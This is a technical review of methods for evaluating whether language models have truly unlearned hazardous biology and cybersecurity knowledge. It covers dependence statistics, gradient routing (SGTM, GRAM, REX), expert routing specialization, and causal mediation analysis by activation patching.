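Min-K%++ is a standard test that uses token probabilities to judge whether a text was in the training data. Residual information predicted attack success better than Min-K%++ in every case, and this is the only evidence in the three studies that connects a dependence statistic to the durability claim. The connection is loose, since a correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half of the variation in attack success and 0.45 for a fifth. Much of the correlation may come from differences between methods, since a method that barely works would leave both more residual information and more for an attacker to recover. A correlation of that kind wouldn't help an auditor decide whether a model with a low score is safe. RMU had the lowest residual information in every family, yet Jin and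 colleagues largely reversed its effects.

The estimator gives a lower bound, so a high score is a reason to fail a model. Goel and colleagues make this point, but they also suggest that a score near zero could serve as a certificate of unlearning, which a lower bound can't provide. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the information claim by measuring the mutual information between a network's intermediate features and the labels it should forget.

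### Comparing two halves of a dataset

*Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses HSIC to judge whether an image classifier was trained on a given set of images. Its method, split-half dependence evaluation, divides the set into two random halves and calculates HSIC between the two halves' activations. It then shuffles the second half and repeats the calculation, 200 times in all. The auditor compares the resulting values with those from two reference sets, one used to train the classifier and one not, and assigns the images to whichever set has the closer values.

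To measure accuracy, the researchers trained classifiers on 90% of the data and tested whether the method could tell subsets of that 90% from subsets of the remaining 10%. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of training subsets that the method identifies with the share of subsets it labels as training data that are labeled correctly. Labeling every subset as training data would score 0.67.

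| Dataset and network | 400 images | 1,000 images | 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SVHN, AllCNN | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The method clearly detects something, particularly with large subsets and ResNet-18 classifiers, but it is doubtful that this is dependence between the halves. HSIC needs paired observations, such as an activation and the answer to the same question. Here, images are paired only by their position in each half, and the pairing changes with every shuffle. *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2007) describes the same kind of shuffling as a way to find what values HSIC takes when two variables are independent.

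Gretton and colleagues show that when the variables are independent, with $n$ pairs and a kernel that gives every point a similarity of 1 to itself, the usual estimate averages

$$\frac{1}{n}\,(1-\bar k_X)(1-\bar k_Y),$$

where $\bar k_X$ and $\bar k_Y$ are the average similarities between two separate draws of each variable. Averaging over all possible shuffles of two fixed halves gives essentially the same formula, with the average similarity between different images in each half. Nothing in it depends on how the halves relate to each other. It depends only on how spread out the activations are within each half.

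Suppose the average similarity between two images is 0.6 for training images and 0.7 for unseen ones, perhaps because training pushes apart the activations for different classes. With 500 images in each half, the average score is 0.00032 for the training images and 0.00018 for the unseen ones. The gap is large even though the halves are unrelated in both cases.

Zhang, Li and colleagues offer a different explanation. Training on a set of images shifts the network's parameters, and they argue that this shift makes the two halves dependent because it affects the activations for both. Images that the network never trained on cause no such shift. The derivation holds the trained parameters fixed and treats images from the two halves as independent draws. It uses this independence to set several covariance terms to zero but keeps the term for the shared shift. The same reasoning would make that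 term zero too, because the shift is constant once training is over.

In one experiment, a small network was trained on batches whose membership never changed. Data points from the same batch scored higher than points from different batches, with a p-value of about $10^{-54}$. However, the test treats values from repeated shuffles of the same points as separate observations. The p-value shows that the two sets of points differ, but not that the difference would recur with other batches.

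One result is weak evidence that spread isn't the whole explanation. Two measures of the distance between activation distributions should also respond to spread, but their F1 scores were 0.70 and 0.89 for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.95 for the split-half method. These measures may be noisier, though, because they also respond to other differences between subsets. The researchers could separate the explanations by classifying subsets from $\bar k$ alone, which involves no pairing.

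The test's results have little to do with capability. Zhang, Li and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 classifiers after unlearning. For a classifier unlearned by randomly relabeling the forgotten images, the test judged 83% of the forgotten subsets to be outside the training data, compared with 94% for a retrained classifier. The relabeled classifier still identified 98.6% of the forgotten images correctly, and the retrained one 93.3%. That is acceptable when the purpose is to erase the influence of particular photographs, because a classifier should still recognize cats after forgetting some pictures of them. But if a language model still answered hazardous questions this well after unlearning, the claim that the hazardous knowledge had been removed would be false.

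## Do activity and gradient measures agree with deletion in models built with removable modules?

If a model has a removable module, an auditor can check internal measures against the effect of deleting it. The auditor can measure how much the model uses the module when processing hazardous text, or how strongly such text would change the module's parameters, then delete the module and test what hazardous knowledge remains. In the models that Jin and colleagues built with REX, routing weight and deletion give very different results. The added experts receive about 70% of the routing weight on biology text, but deleting them removes at most a third of the model's above-chance score on hazardous biology questions.

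### Choosing where a network learns

Early work looked for modules in networks not designed to have them. In 2021, Hod, Filan and colleagues clustered neurons by their correlated activity, or by the weights connecting them, and found that some clusters mattered more to the network than random groups of neurons. But clustering only describes how training happened to divide tasks among neurons, so a developer can't use it to put virology knowledge in one part of the network. Training a network to form separate clusters may not help either. Roland and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Golechha and colleagues in which this made the network's circuits smaller but no more specialized by task.

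Gradient routing, from 2024, lets the developer choose the place in advance. In ordinary training, a procedure called backpropagation calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the model's error. It works backward from the output, passing the error signal from each point in the network to the points that feed it. Cloud and colleagues multiply this signal by weights that depend on the data:

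$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

$L$ is the error, and the sum covers every point $u$ that takes input from $v$. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. The forward pass doesn't change, so the whole network still processes hazardous text, but only the chosen part learns from it.

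Later methods follow the same principle with different rules:

| Method | What hazardous text updates | What ordinary text updates | What the developer deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing (2024) | Mainly the designated neurons in chosen layers | Everything | The designated neurons |
| SGTM (December 2025) | Only the designated attention heads and neurons | Everything else, with the designated parts set to zero | The designated heads and neurons |
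| GRAM (July 2026) | The subject's own module, and the shared network on a fixed fraction of batches | The shared network, and sometimes a randomly chosen module | The subject's module |
| REX (October 2026) | Only the added experts and the router | Only the original experts and the router, with the added experts switched off | The added experts and their router entries |

REX works on a finished model, while the other three methods require training from scratch.

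Cloud and colleagues tested their method on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "RNA" and "herpes", to 80 dimensions of the MLPs in the first eight layers. Deleting those dimensions raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on the biology papers that accompany WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone gave no sign that the dimensions were specific to virology. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology with 20 steps on two of the papers. Afterward, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on web text.

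The error on virology stayed 0.17 higher even when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the designated dimensions had picked up more of the subject than the developers had routed there. They call this absorption, and suggest that routing some hazardous text to a region creates features there that are useful for related text. When related text arrives without a label, those features are active and reduce the error, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to reduce by learning the same thing. Absorption didn't occur in DEMix, an earlier design in which only one expert per layer is active at a time. This fits the explanation, because an inactive expert can't reduce the error on unlabeled text.

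Absorption would be valuable because no developer can label all the hazardous text in a training set. A document that a filter misses will train the whole network, but a network with a designated region might still store most of what it learns from that document there.

### Gradient norms in SGTM

*Beyond Data Filtering* uses gradients to test absorption. The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In each layer, they designated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish. After training, they turned off all masking, gave the model new stories, and calculated the relative gradient norm, $\|\nabla_\theta\|/\|\theta\|$, for the designated parameters and for the rest. This ratio of the gradient's length to the parameter vector's length measures how large a relative change each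 story would cause in those parameters.

Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the designated parameters than in the rest, and English stories did the reverse. The designated parameters also responded much more strongly to Spanish than to English. Absorption predicts all of these results. However, the remaining parameters responded almost as strongly to Spanish as to English. From that comparison alone, an auditor would expect the remaining parameters to learn a good deal of Spanish from unlabeled Spanish stories.

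The deletion results were different. Leaving up to about 20% of the Spanish stories unlabeled had little effect on how badly the model predicted Spanish after deletion. The researchers concluded that the norm of the gradients alone may not capture what an update does, and that their direction probably matters too.

Suppose 10,000 Spanish stories each change one parameter by one unit. If all the changes have the same sign, the parameter moves by 10,000 units. If the signs are random, it typically ends up about 100 units from where it started. The average gradient norm is 1 in both cases, even though the parameter moves about 100 times as far in the first. Even a model that has finished learning English has sizable gradients on individual English stories, because each story would change the parameters in a different direction.

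Dividing by the length of the parameter vector also affects the comparison between regions. The rest of each layer has 31 times as many heads and neurons as the designated part. If individual parameters are about the same size in both, the parameter vector for the rest is about 5.6 times as long. A relative gradient twice as large in the designated part would then be a smaller change in absolute terms, at 2 units compared with 5.6.

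A gradient of exactly zero is more informative. If hazardous text produced no gradient in the remainder at any point in training, the remainder can't have learned anything from that text. SGTM guarantees this for labeled text by construction, but the remainder can still learn the subject from unlabeled text. A small gradient norm at the end of training doesn't limit how much it learned earlier.

### Leakage and relearning

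The researchers measured how much reached the remainder by comparing it with ordinary training. They trained a series of standard models on all the English stories and increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded how well each one predicted Spanish. They then took an SGTM model, deleted its designated part, and looked up how much Spanish a standard model would need to predict the language equally well. Leakage is this amount divided by the amount of unlabeled Spanish in the SGTM model's training data:

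$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{equivalent tokens in standard training}}{\text{unlabeled tokens in SGTM training}} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

The remainder learned about as much Spanish from 144 million unlabeled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Data filtering has 100% leakage by definition, since an ordinary model learns from every document the filter misses. In the largest SGTM model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. Leakage was consistently higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

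Leakage is much closer to what an auditor needs than a gradient norm is, but here it may understate how much Spanish the model retains. Deletion can make a model assign very low probabilities to all Spanish words, which raises its prediction error even if it still ranks the correct next word above other Spanish words. Elsewhere, the researchers correct for this by adjusting the overall probability of each word after deletion. They didn't apply the correction when they measured leakage, so some of the apparent loss of Spanish could be superficial.

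The relearning test is less open to that objection, because further training would quickly correct a general bias against certain words. For this test the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology. They then fine-tuned it on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

| Model | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
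|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Trained without biology articles | 85 million |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 million |
| SGTM, designated part deleted | 92 million |

The whole training set contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, and the SGTM model needed about two-thirds of that amount to catch up. This is good evidence for the durability claim in a small model. Part of the advantage may come from SGTM's slightly worse general performance, which is equivalent to losing 5 or 6% of the training compute. When the researchers compared the SGTM model with filtered models stopped early to match its general performance, it eventually relearned at the same pace as the model trained without biology articles.

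The models were far too small to answer WMDP questions. Spanish and Wikipedia biology are only stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. The researchers also expect that someone could still supply the missing information in the prompt.

### GRAM and the compute ratio

GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject to every MLP layer. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

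where $E_1$ is the shared MLP, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. The shared MLP is always on. GRAM has no router, so the developer decides which modules are on, and deleting one means fixing its $m_i$ at 0.

Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio. Suppose an ordinary model trained on everything for 20,000 steps ends with a prediction error of 2.5 on virology, and that its error was 2.8 after 8,000 steps. Another model with an error of 2.8 on virology has a compute ratio of 8,000/20,000, or 0.4. To calculate this, they fit a curve to the ordinary model's error during training,

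$$L(s) = A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha},$$

where $s$ is the number of steps and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. They use the curve to convert both models' final errors into steps and divide one by the other. The ratio makes subjects comparable, because late in training even a small drop in error takes a great deal of computing.

An experiment with children's stories shows that a model that has never seen a subject doesn't score 0. The experiment treated four story topics, including alien encounters, as restricted. After removal, each model was fine-tuned on 128 text samples from each removed topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set.

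| Method | Other stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on removed topics, since most of the words in a story about aliens could appear in any story. An auditor should therefore compare a compute ratio with that of a filtered model, and by that standard GRAM did well. Its outputs also changed as expected. Given an opening where a boy hears a whirring sound outside before dawn, the model with the alien module on had him meet a small glowing alien. With the module off, the boy found tiny robots working in the fields.

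For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on web text, code and scientific papers, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as restricted subjects. GRAM roughly matched the filtered models on general text and on both retained and removed subjects. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as the filtered models, while fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt. Filtering took five times as much training compute because each of the five combinations of subjects required a separate model.

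They then replaced a module's on-off switch with a dial. As they turned it from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on the module's subject rose steadily to about 1 (0.98 for virology), while the ratio on general text didn't change. This is strong evidence that the module mediates the difference in performance between off and on. It doesn't rule out virology knowledge in the shared network, since the dial affects only what the module adds.

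In GRAM, counting gradient updates would badly mislead an auditor about what the shared network has learned. The virology training text contained 40 million tokens, and GRAM sampled it three times as often as the ordinary model did. Half of those batches also updated the shared network, so it received about 60 million tokens' worth of virology updates, more than the ordinary model. Yet with the virology module removed, the shared network predicted virology about as badly as a model never trained on the subject. The module was active during all those updates and had probably already learned most of what was specific to virology, leaving the shared network little to correct.

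The number of updates still matters when everything else is equal. In the stories experiment, the researchers varied the fraction of restricted batches that updated the shared network. As this fraction rose from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89 before fine-tuning and from 0.78 to 0.97 after it. At a fraction of 1, deletion still lowered performance, but a little fine-tuning restored nearly all of it. An auditor could therefore use the fraction to rank versions of one model, but couldn't convert it into an amount of remaining knowledge without deleting the module.

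GRAM also gave the clearest evidence of absorption in a realistic setting. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data and updated all the modules on the unlabeled half, GRAM's compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, GRAM's ratio was only slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. They list absorption as an unconfirmed explanation because they didn't trace where the model stored what it learned from the unlabeled text.

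Across seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM stayed close to a filtered model, and both fell further behind the ordinary model on removed subjects as size increased. Both also became harder to restore by fine-tuning, but the test became easier to pass because the fine-tuning set stayed at about 0.5 million tokens per subject while the training set's text on each subject grew with the model. The attacker had about a fifth as much virology text as the smallest model's training set contained, but only 0.2% as much as the largest's. A determined attacker wouldn't be limited to so little text.

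### Routing weight in REX

REX starts by finding the experts that a model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. For each expert $i$, Jin and colleagues calculate

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{harm}} - f_i^{\text{std}},$$

where the two terms are how often the router selects the expert on hazardous and on general text. They copy the eight experts with the highest $\Delta_i$ in each layer and weaken the originals by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. The copies are the removable experts. Choosing experts by $f_i^{\text{harm}}$ alone would tend to pick general-purpose ones that are busy on every subject.

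The next stage, relocation, follows the rules in the table of methods, with attention and the other shared parts held fixed. An additional loss pushes hazardous text toward the added experts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mass}} = \lambda_h \max(0,\ \tau_h - \bar z).$$

Here $\bar z$ is the routing share (the average fraction of routing weight that goes to the added experts), $\tau_h$ is the developers' target for it, and $\lambda_h$ sets the strength of the loss. Similar losses keep general text away from the added experts.

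On biology text, relocation raised the routing share from 17–27% to 65–76% across the three models. On cybersecurity text, it rose from 15–22% to 35–47%. The target $\tau_h$ was 75% for Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 and 65% for Gemma 4, so the biology result is mostly evidence that training met its target, rather than that the knowledge has moved. As with HSIC in PINT, a statistic is weaker evidence when developers have optimized it.

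The share can also rise without any knowledge entering the added experts. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 with biology, the added experts had a learning rate of zero during relocation, so they remained slightly noisy copies of existing experts while the router learned to select them more often.

Deleting the added experts had much less effect than you would expect from their share of the routing. The last column below gives the drop in the WMDP score as a percentage of the original score's margin above the 25% that guessing would give.

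| Subject and model | Before deletion | After deletion | Above-chance score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 81.8% | 62.9% | 33% |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 79.4% | 64.3% | 28% |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 76.2% | 70.2% | 12% |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6% | 43.2% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39% |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 49.6% | 48.1% | 6% |

Routing share doesn't even rank the subjects in the same order as deletion does. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the added experts had a much lower routing share on cybersecurity than on biology, but deleting them removed a larger part of the cybersecurity score than of the biology score.

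The main reason is probably that the router replaces a deleted expert with the one that has the next-highest score, then rescales the selected experts' weights to add up to 1. The replacements may include the weakened originals from which the deleted experts came. Attention and the shared experts also remain, and relocation never changed them. The routing share shows which experts the intact model uses, but it doesn't measure how well the others would do in their place.

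In Intern-S2, the added biology experts received 20% of the routing weight on general text, despite training losses meant to keep general text away from them. Deleting them lowered the MMLU score only from 83.2% to 82.3%, so the rest of the model replaced them well.

Jin and colleagues also ran relocation on Intern-S2 with parts of the method removed. Deletion lowered the biology score by 15.1 points with the full method, which includes the routing losses, and by 15.8 points with gradient masking alone. The score after deletion was lower with the full method (64.3% compared with 68.4%), but only because it had already fallen further before deletion. So the routing losses, which raise the routing share, didn't make the model depend more on the added experts for its answers.

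An exact zero would again be more informative than a high or low value. If the router never selects an expert while the model processes a prompt and writes its answer, deleting that expert can't change the answer. A share gives no comparable guarantee about the rest of the network unless it reaches 100% in every layer, and even then the shared parts could hold the knowledge.

### Controls, cleanup and restoration

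Part of the drop after deletion might come from damage to the network rather than the loss of biology knowledge. To check this, Jin and colleagues deleted eight randomly chosen original experts from each layer of Intern-S2 and kept the added ones. Over five repeats, the biology score averaged 78.9%, compared with 79.4% before any deletion and 64.3% after deleting the added experts. Both kinds of deletion lowered the MMLU score by about the same small amount.

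This rules out the possibility that deleting any eight experts per layer would have the same effect. But the control matched only the number of experts, not how much the model used them. The 256 original experts in each layer shared roughly 30% of the routing weight on biology text, so eight random ones would receive about 1%, compared with about 70% for the added experts. A stricter control would delete the original experts with the most routing weight on biology text, or a set whose deletion disrupts the model on general text as much as deleting the added experts does.

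Deletion left most of the biology score intact, so the developers then applied RMU to the remaining experts in three early layers. This lowered the score to 32.4% in Qwen3.5, 29.6% in Intern-S2 and 33.6% in Gemma 4. These results support the removal claim under the benchmark's standard prompts, but they depend on an unlearning step as well as deletion, and RMU accounted for most of the total drop in all three models.

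Putting the added experts back after RMU raised Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues conclude that these experts store the hazardous knowledge. However, the experts hadn't changed since the first deletion, when removing them had lowered the score by only 18.9 points. They now made a difference of 48.4 points because RMU had damaged the parts of the network that had compensated for their removal. Backup heads in GPT-2 Small similarly hid the importance of the main heads until researchers ablated both.

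The result also fits with much of the knowledge being stored elsewhere. RMU changed only three early layers, so facts stored in later layers may have survived it. The restored experts in those three layers would let the network process biology text without relying on the damaged ones, and the later layers could then use the facts they still hold. Restoring the added experts in only those three layers would help distinguish the two explanations. If the score recovered fully, the added experts in the other layers couldn't be the main store of the knowledge.

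### What fine-tuning restored

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of each model on the same 250 million tokens of general instruction data without life sciences. These are the scores on hazardous biology:

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Added experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Added experts deleted, RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
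| Fine-tuning with the added experts attached, then deletion | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU without relocation or deletion | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| RMU without relocation or deletion, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

The paper's main results are the scores of 42.8%, 55.0% and 41.3%, from models that the developers fine-tuned with the added experts attached before deleting those experts. This procedure is sensible for a company that does its own fine-tuning before release. The router sends biology-related text to the added experts, so they absorb many of the relevant updates, and deleting the experts removes those updates. After the same fine-tuning, the best of the other unlearning methods that left the models usable scored between 60.8% and 76.0%.

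Someone who downloads the public model has to fine-tune it without the added experts, so the scores of 63.0%, 64.6% and 55.7% are the better guide to durability. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, these scores are almost exactly the same as after deletion alone. Fine-tuning seems to have undone only the RMU step, although equal scores don't prove that the model is using the same knowledge. Gemma 4's score, however, stayed well below the 70.2% it had after deletion.

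The improvement over RMU alone is still substantial, at about 16 points in each model. It survived fine-tuning on data unrelated to biology, which is more than the other unlearning methods achieved. But all three models scored above 55%, which means they recovered a good deal of hazardous knowledge from data that didn't teach it, so that knowledge must still have been in the remainder. The durability claim therefore fails for biology even without fine-tuning on hazardous text.

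The results for cybersecurity are better than for biology. After deletion, RMU and fine-tuning without the added experts, all three models scored about 36%, while the original models scored 51% to 59% after the same fine-tuning. The routing share, which was much higher for biology, had suggested the opposite.

### Whether experts specialize by subject

Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on whether auditors could skip the added experts and find a natural biology module in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model by looking at which experts it uses. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, grouped the questions in MMLU into nine broad subjects and averaged each expert's routing weights on each subject in three models. They then listed the most-used experts for each subject and, for every pair of subjects, divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on either.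 This ratio averaged about 0.87. For a model that uses eight experts per token, two subjects that shared seven of their top eight would score 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs must have had nearly identical lists.

A small group of experts, which the researchers call a standing committee, received most of the routing weight on every subject. Based on a qualitative analysis, they suggest that this group handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts handle particular subjects. If so, an auditor who ranked experts by their weight on biology would mostly find the committee. Deleting it would damage the whole model, and experts with little weight might hold more of the virology knowledge. REX avoids this error by subtracting each expert's use on general text.

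The overlap may be partly due to how the researchers measured it. They generally recorded routing at the last token of each prompt, which in a multiple-choice test is often part of a format shared by every subject. The earlier tokens, where words like "capsid" appear, could use quite different experts. Other researchers have found marked differences between subjects when they averaged over whole documents. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) also describes how difficult specialization is to measure on real text. It lists proposed metrics based on which tokens experts receive, the effect of excluding top experts, and the similarity of experts' outputs, and finds the newer metrics hard to interpret.

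Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why routing can differ between subjects even if experts don't store separate subjects. A router multiplies a token's vector $h$ by a matrix $P$ to get a score for each expert. For two tokens, the scores can differ by at most

$$\|Ph_1 - Ph_2\| \le \|P\|\,\|h_1 - h_2\|,$$

where $\|P\|$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar scores. The researchers prove a tighter version of this bound and confirmed the pattern in five models. Biology texts tend to use the same experts because their vectors are similar, and their vectors are similar partly because they contain the same words. Routing can show that a model distinguishes biology from law, but not that it knows any virology.

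The reverse doesn't hold, since tokens with very different vectors can get similar scores. In deep layers, unrelated texts sometimes used almost identical experts while the model processed the prompt. The experts it hardly used on the prompt still mattered when it generated the answer, and routing on the prompt failed to predict routing during the answer. These results are another reason to be cautious about the routing shares in REX, which Jin and colleagues measured on passages from the training texts rather than on questions or the model's own answers.

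Developers can also train a model to use its experts in a more modular way without labeling any subjects. *EMO* (2026) describes a method that relies on the boundaries between documents, since one document usually stays on one subject. For each document, the method averages the routing probabilities over all $T$ tokens and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right).$$

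Every token in the document must choose its experts from this pool. If $d$ equals the number of experts each token uses, all the document's tokens use the same experts. If $d$ is the total number of experts, the model trains as usual.

This should make routing patterns much cleaner, but the restriction itself would partly cause the clean pattern, as in REX. The pools can overlap, the shared experts and attention still learn from every document, and no rule gives hazardous virology a separate pool from the rest of biology. A developer would have to delete a pool and test the model on virology and neighboring subjects to find out what the pool holds.

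## What do interventions and fine-tuning tests add?

Deleting an expert shows how much worse a model performs without it. To find out whether the rest of the network can reach the answer another way, an auditor can use finer interventions, such as replacing one component's output with its output from a different prompt while everything else runs normally. Statisticians defined the quantities these experiments measure long before language models existed, to study how treatments work in people.

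### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let $x$ be a hazardous question and $x^*$ a reference prompt, such as the same question with a meaningless placeholder instead of the toxin's name. As before, C is the output of the designated module and Y is how strongly the model favors the correct answer to $x$. $C_x$ and $Y_x$ are their values on $x$, and $Y_{x,c}$ is the score when the prompt is $x$ but somebody forces the module's output to be $c$. In this notation, the effects of changing the prompt from $x^*$ to $x$ are

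$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]\\
\text{controlled direct effect at } c &= E[Y_{x,c}] - E[Y_{x^*,c}]\\
\text{natural direct effect} &= E[Y_{x,\,C_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]\\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= E[Y_{x^*,\,C_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]
\end{aligned}$$

The definitions follow Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which first appeared in 2001. The controlled direct effect is the effect of changing only the prompt while the module's output is held at a chosen value. The natural direct effect is the effect of changing the prompt while the module's output is held at whatever it was on the reference prompt. The natural indirect effect is the effect of changing only the module's output while keeping the reference prompt. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the controlled direct effect to a 1986 paper by Robins. Pearl credits Robins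 and Greenland with using essentially the same idea as the natural direct effect in epidemiology in 1992.

Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only while on the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without it the patient would take no aspirin, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. If a doctor fixes the aspirin at a normal dose, the drug has a controlled direct effect.

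A network can behave in the same way. Let X be 1 for the hazardous question and 0 for the reference prompt. Suppose the module is on (C = 1) only when X = 1, and

$$Y = C + XC.$$

The term $XC$ is a route through the remainder that works only while the module is on. The total effect is 2, the natural indirect effect is 1, and the natural direct effect is 0. The controlled direct effect is 0 with the module off and 1 with it on, so an auditor who only deleted the module would miss this route. The natural effects don't add up to the total effect because the two routes interact. Pearl proves that in general the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from $x$ to $x^*$. In this example, the reverse indirect effect is −2, so the total effect is 0 − (−2) = 2. In linear models, this formula reduces to the sum of the direct and indirect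 effects.

The pathway claim therefore amounts to a controlled direct effect of zero for each relevant pair of prompts and each suitable value of the module:

$$Y_{x,c} - Y_{x^*,c} = 0.$$

This version does not average the effect across questions, because a route that raised the score on some questions and lowered it on others could average zero. The values of $c$ should include zero and outputs of normal strength, but none that contains the answer. For example, if the module's output were a list of antidotes, the remainder could use the question to pick the right one, even if it held no knowledge of antidotes. Y should also compare the correct answer with a plausible wrong one from the same subject. Otherwise, a remainder that only recognized the subject would show a direct effect by favoring every technical term.

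### Estimating the effects by patching

Activation patching means replacing a component's activations during a run and measuring how the output changes. An auditor can estimate all the effects for one pair of prompts as follows:

1. Run the model on $x$, and record the module's output $C_x$ and the score $Y_x$.
2. Run it on $x^*$, and record $C_{x^*}$ and $Y_{x^*}$. The difference between the two scores is the total effect.
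3. Run $x^*$ again, but overwrite the module's output with $C_x$ and let the later layers compute as usual. Subtracting $Y_{x^*}$ from the new score gives the natural indirect effect.
4. Run $x$ again, but overwrite the module's output with $C_{x^*}$. Subtracting $Y_{x^*}$ gives the natural direct effect.
5. Run both prompts with the module fixed at the same value $c$. The difference between the scores is the controlled direct effect.

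Ablation is the case where $c = 0$. Researchers usually report the drop on hazardous questions, $Y_x - Y_{x,0}$, which measures what the module contributes. The controlled direct effect, $Y_{x,0} - Y_{x^*,0}$, measures what the model can still do without the module. For example, Qwen3.5 scored 18.9 points lower without its added biology experts but remained 37.9 points above guessing, and the important number for the pathway claim is the 37.9 points.

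Patching avoids the false alarm that partial correlation gave in the earlier example with H, C, R and Y when the summary of C was noisy. The auditor overwrites the module's entire output, so there is no need to summarize it. With C held fixed this way, raising H by one unit leaves Y unchanged if R has no effect on Y. If R also affects Y, with strength 0.217, Y rises by $0.8 \times 0.217 \approx 0.17$.

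Patching the module alone doesn't expose routes that cancel. In the version where R raises the answer and S lowers it by the same amount, raising H with C held fixed changes Y by $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$. To expose the route through R, the auditor also has to hold S at its reference value, and then Y rises by 0.4. Pearl calls the effect along a chosen set of routes a path-specific effect. The corresponding experiment in a network is path patching, which replaces the signal one component sends to another without changing the sender's other connections. Barez and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation because there are so many possible paths.

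### Common causes of the module and the answer

Epidemiologists often have to estimate direct and indirect effects from records, without controlling the mediator. They must then assume that they have measured every common cause of any two of the treatment, the mediator and the outcome. For natural effects, *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) adds the condition that the treatment must not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Suppose researchers want to know how much of an exercise program's benefit to the heart comes from weight loss. The condition fails if the program also changes people's diets, because diet affects both weight and the heart.

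The assumption that the prompt affects no common cause of the module and the answer fails almost everywhere in a transformer. If the module is at layer 12, for example, the prompt affects layer 5, which affects both the module and the answer through the residual stream. Estimating the controlled direct effect requires a weaker assumption, because an analyst can adjust for common causes that the prompt affects, provided they are measured. But in a network, conditioning on all of the module's inputs fixes its output, which leaves no variation from which to estimate its effect.

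When an auditor patches a module, the auditor sets its output, so nothing earlier in the network can influence it. A common cause, recorded or not, therefore can't create a false association between the module and the answer. Robins and Greenland also pointed out that measuring natural effects in people would mean testing the same group both with and without the treatment. Treated patients can't become untreated again, but a network can process both prompts from an identical starting point. An auditor can also calculate path-specific effects in a network by sending different values to different components, while such effects can be impossible to estimate from records even without hidden common causes.

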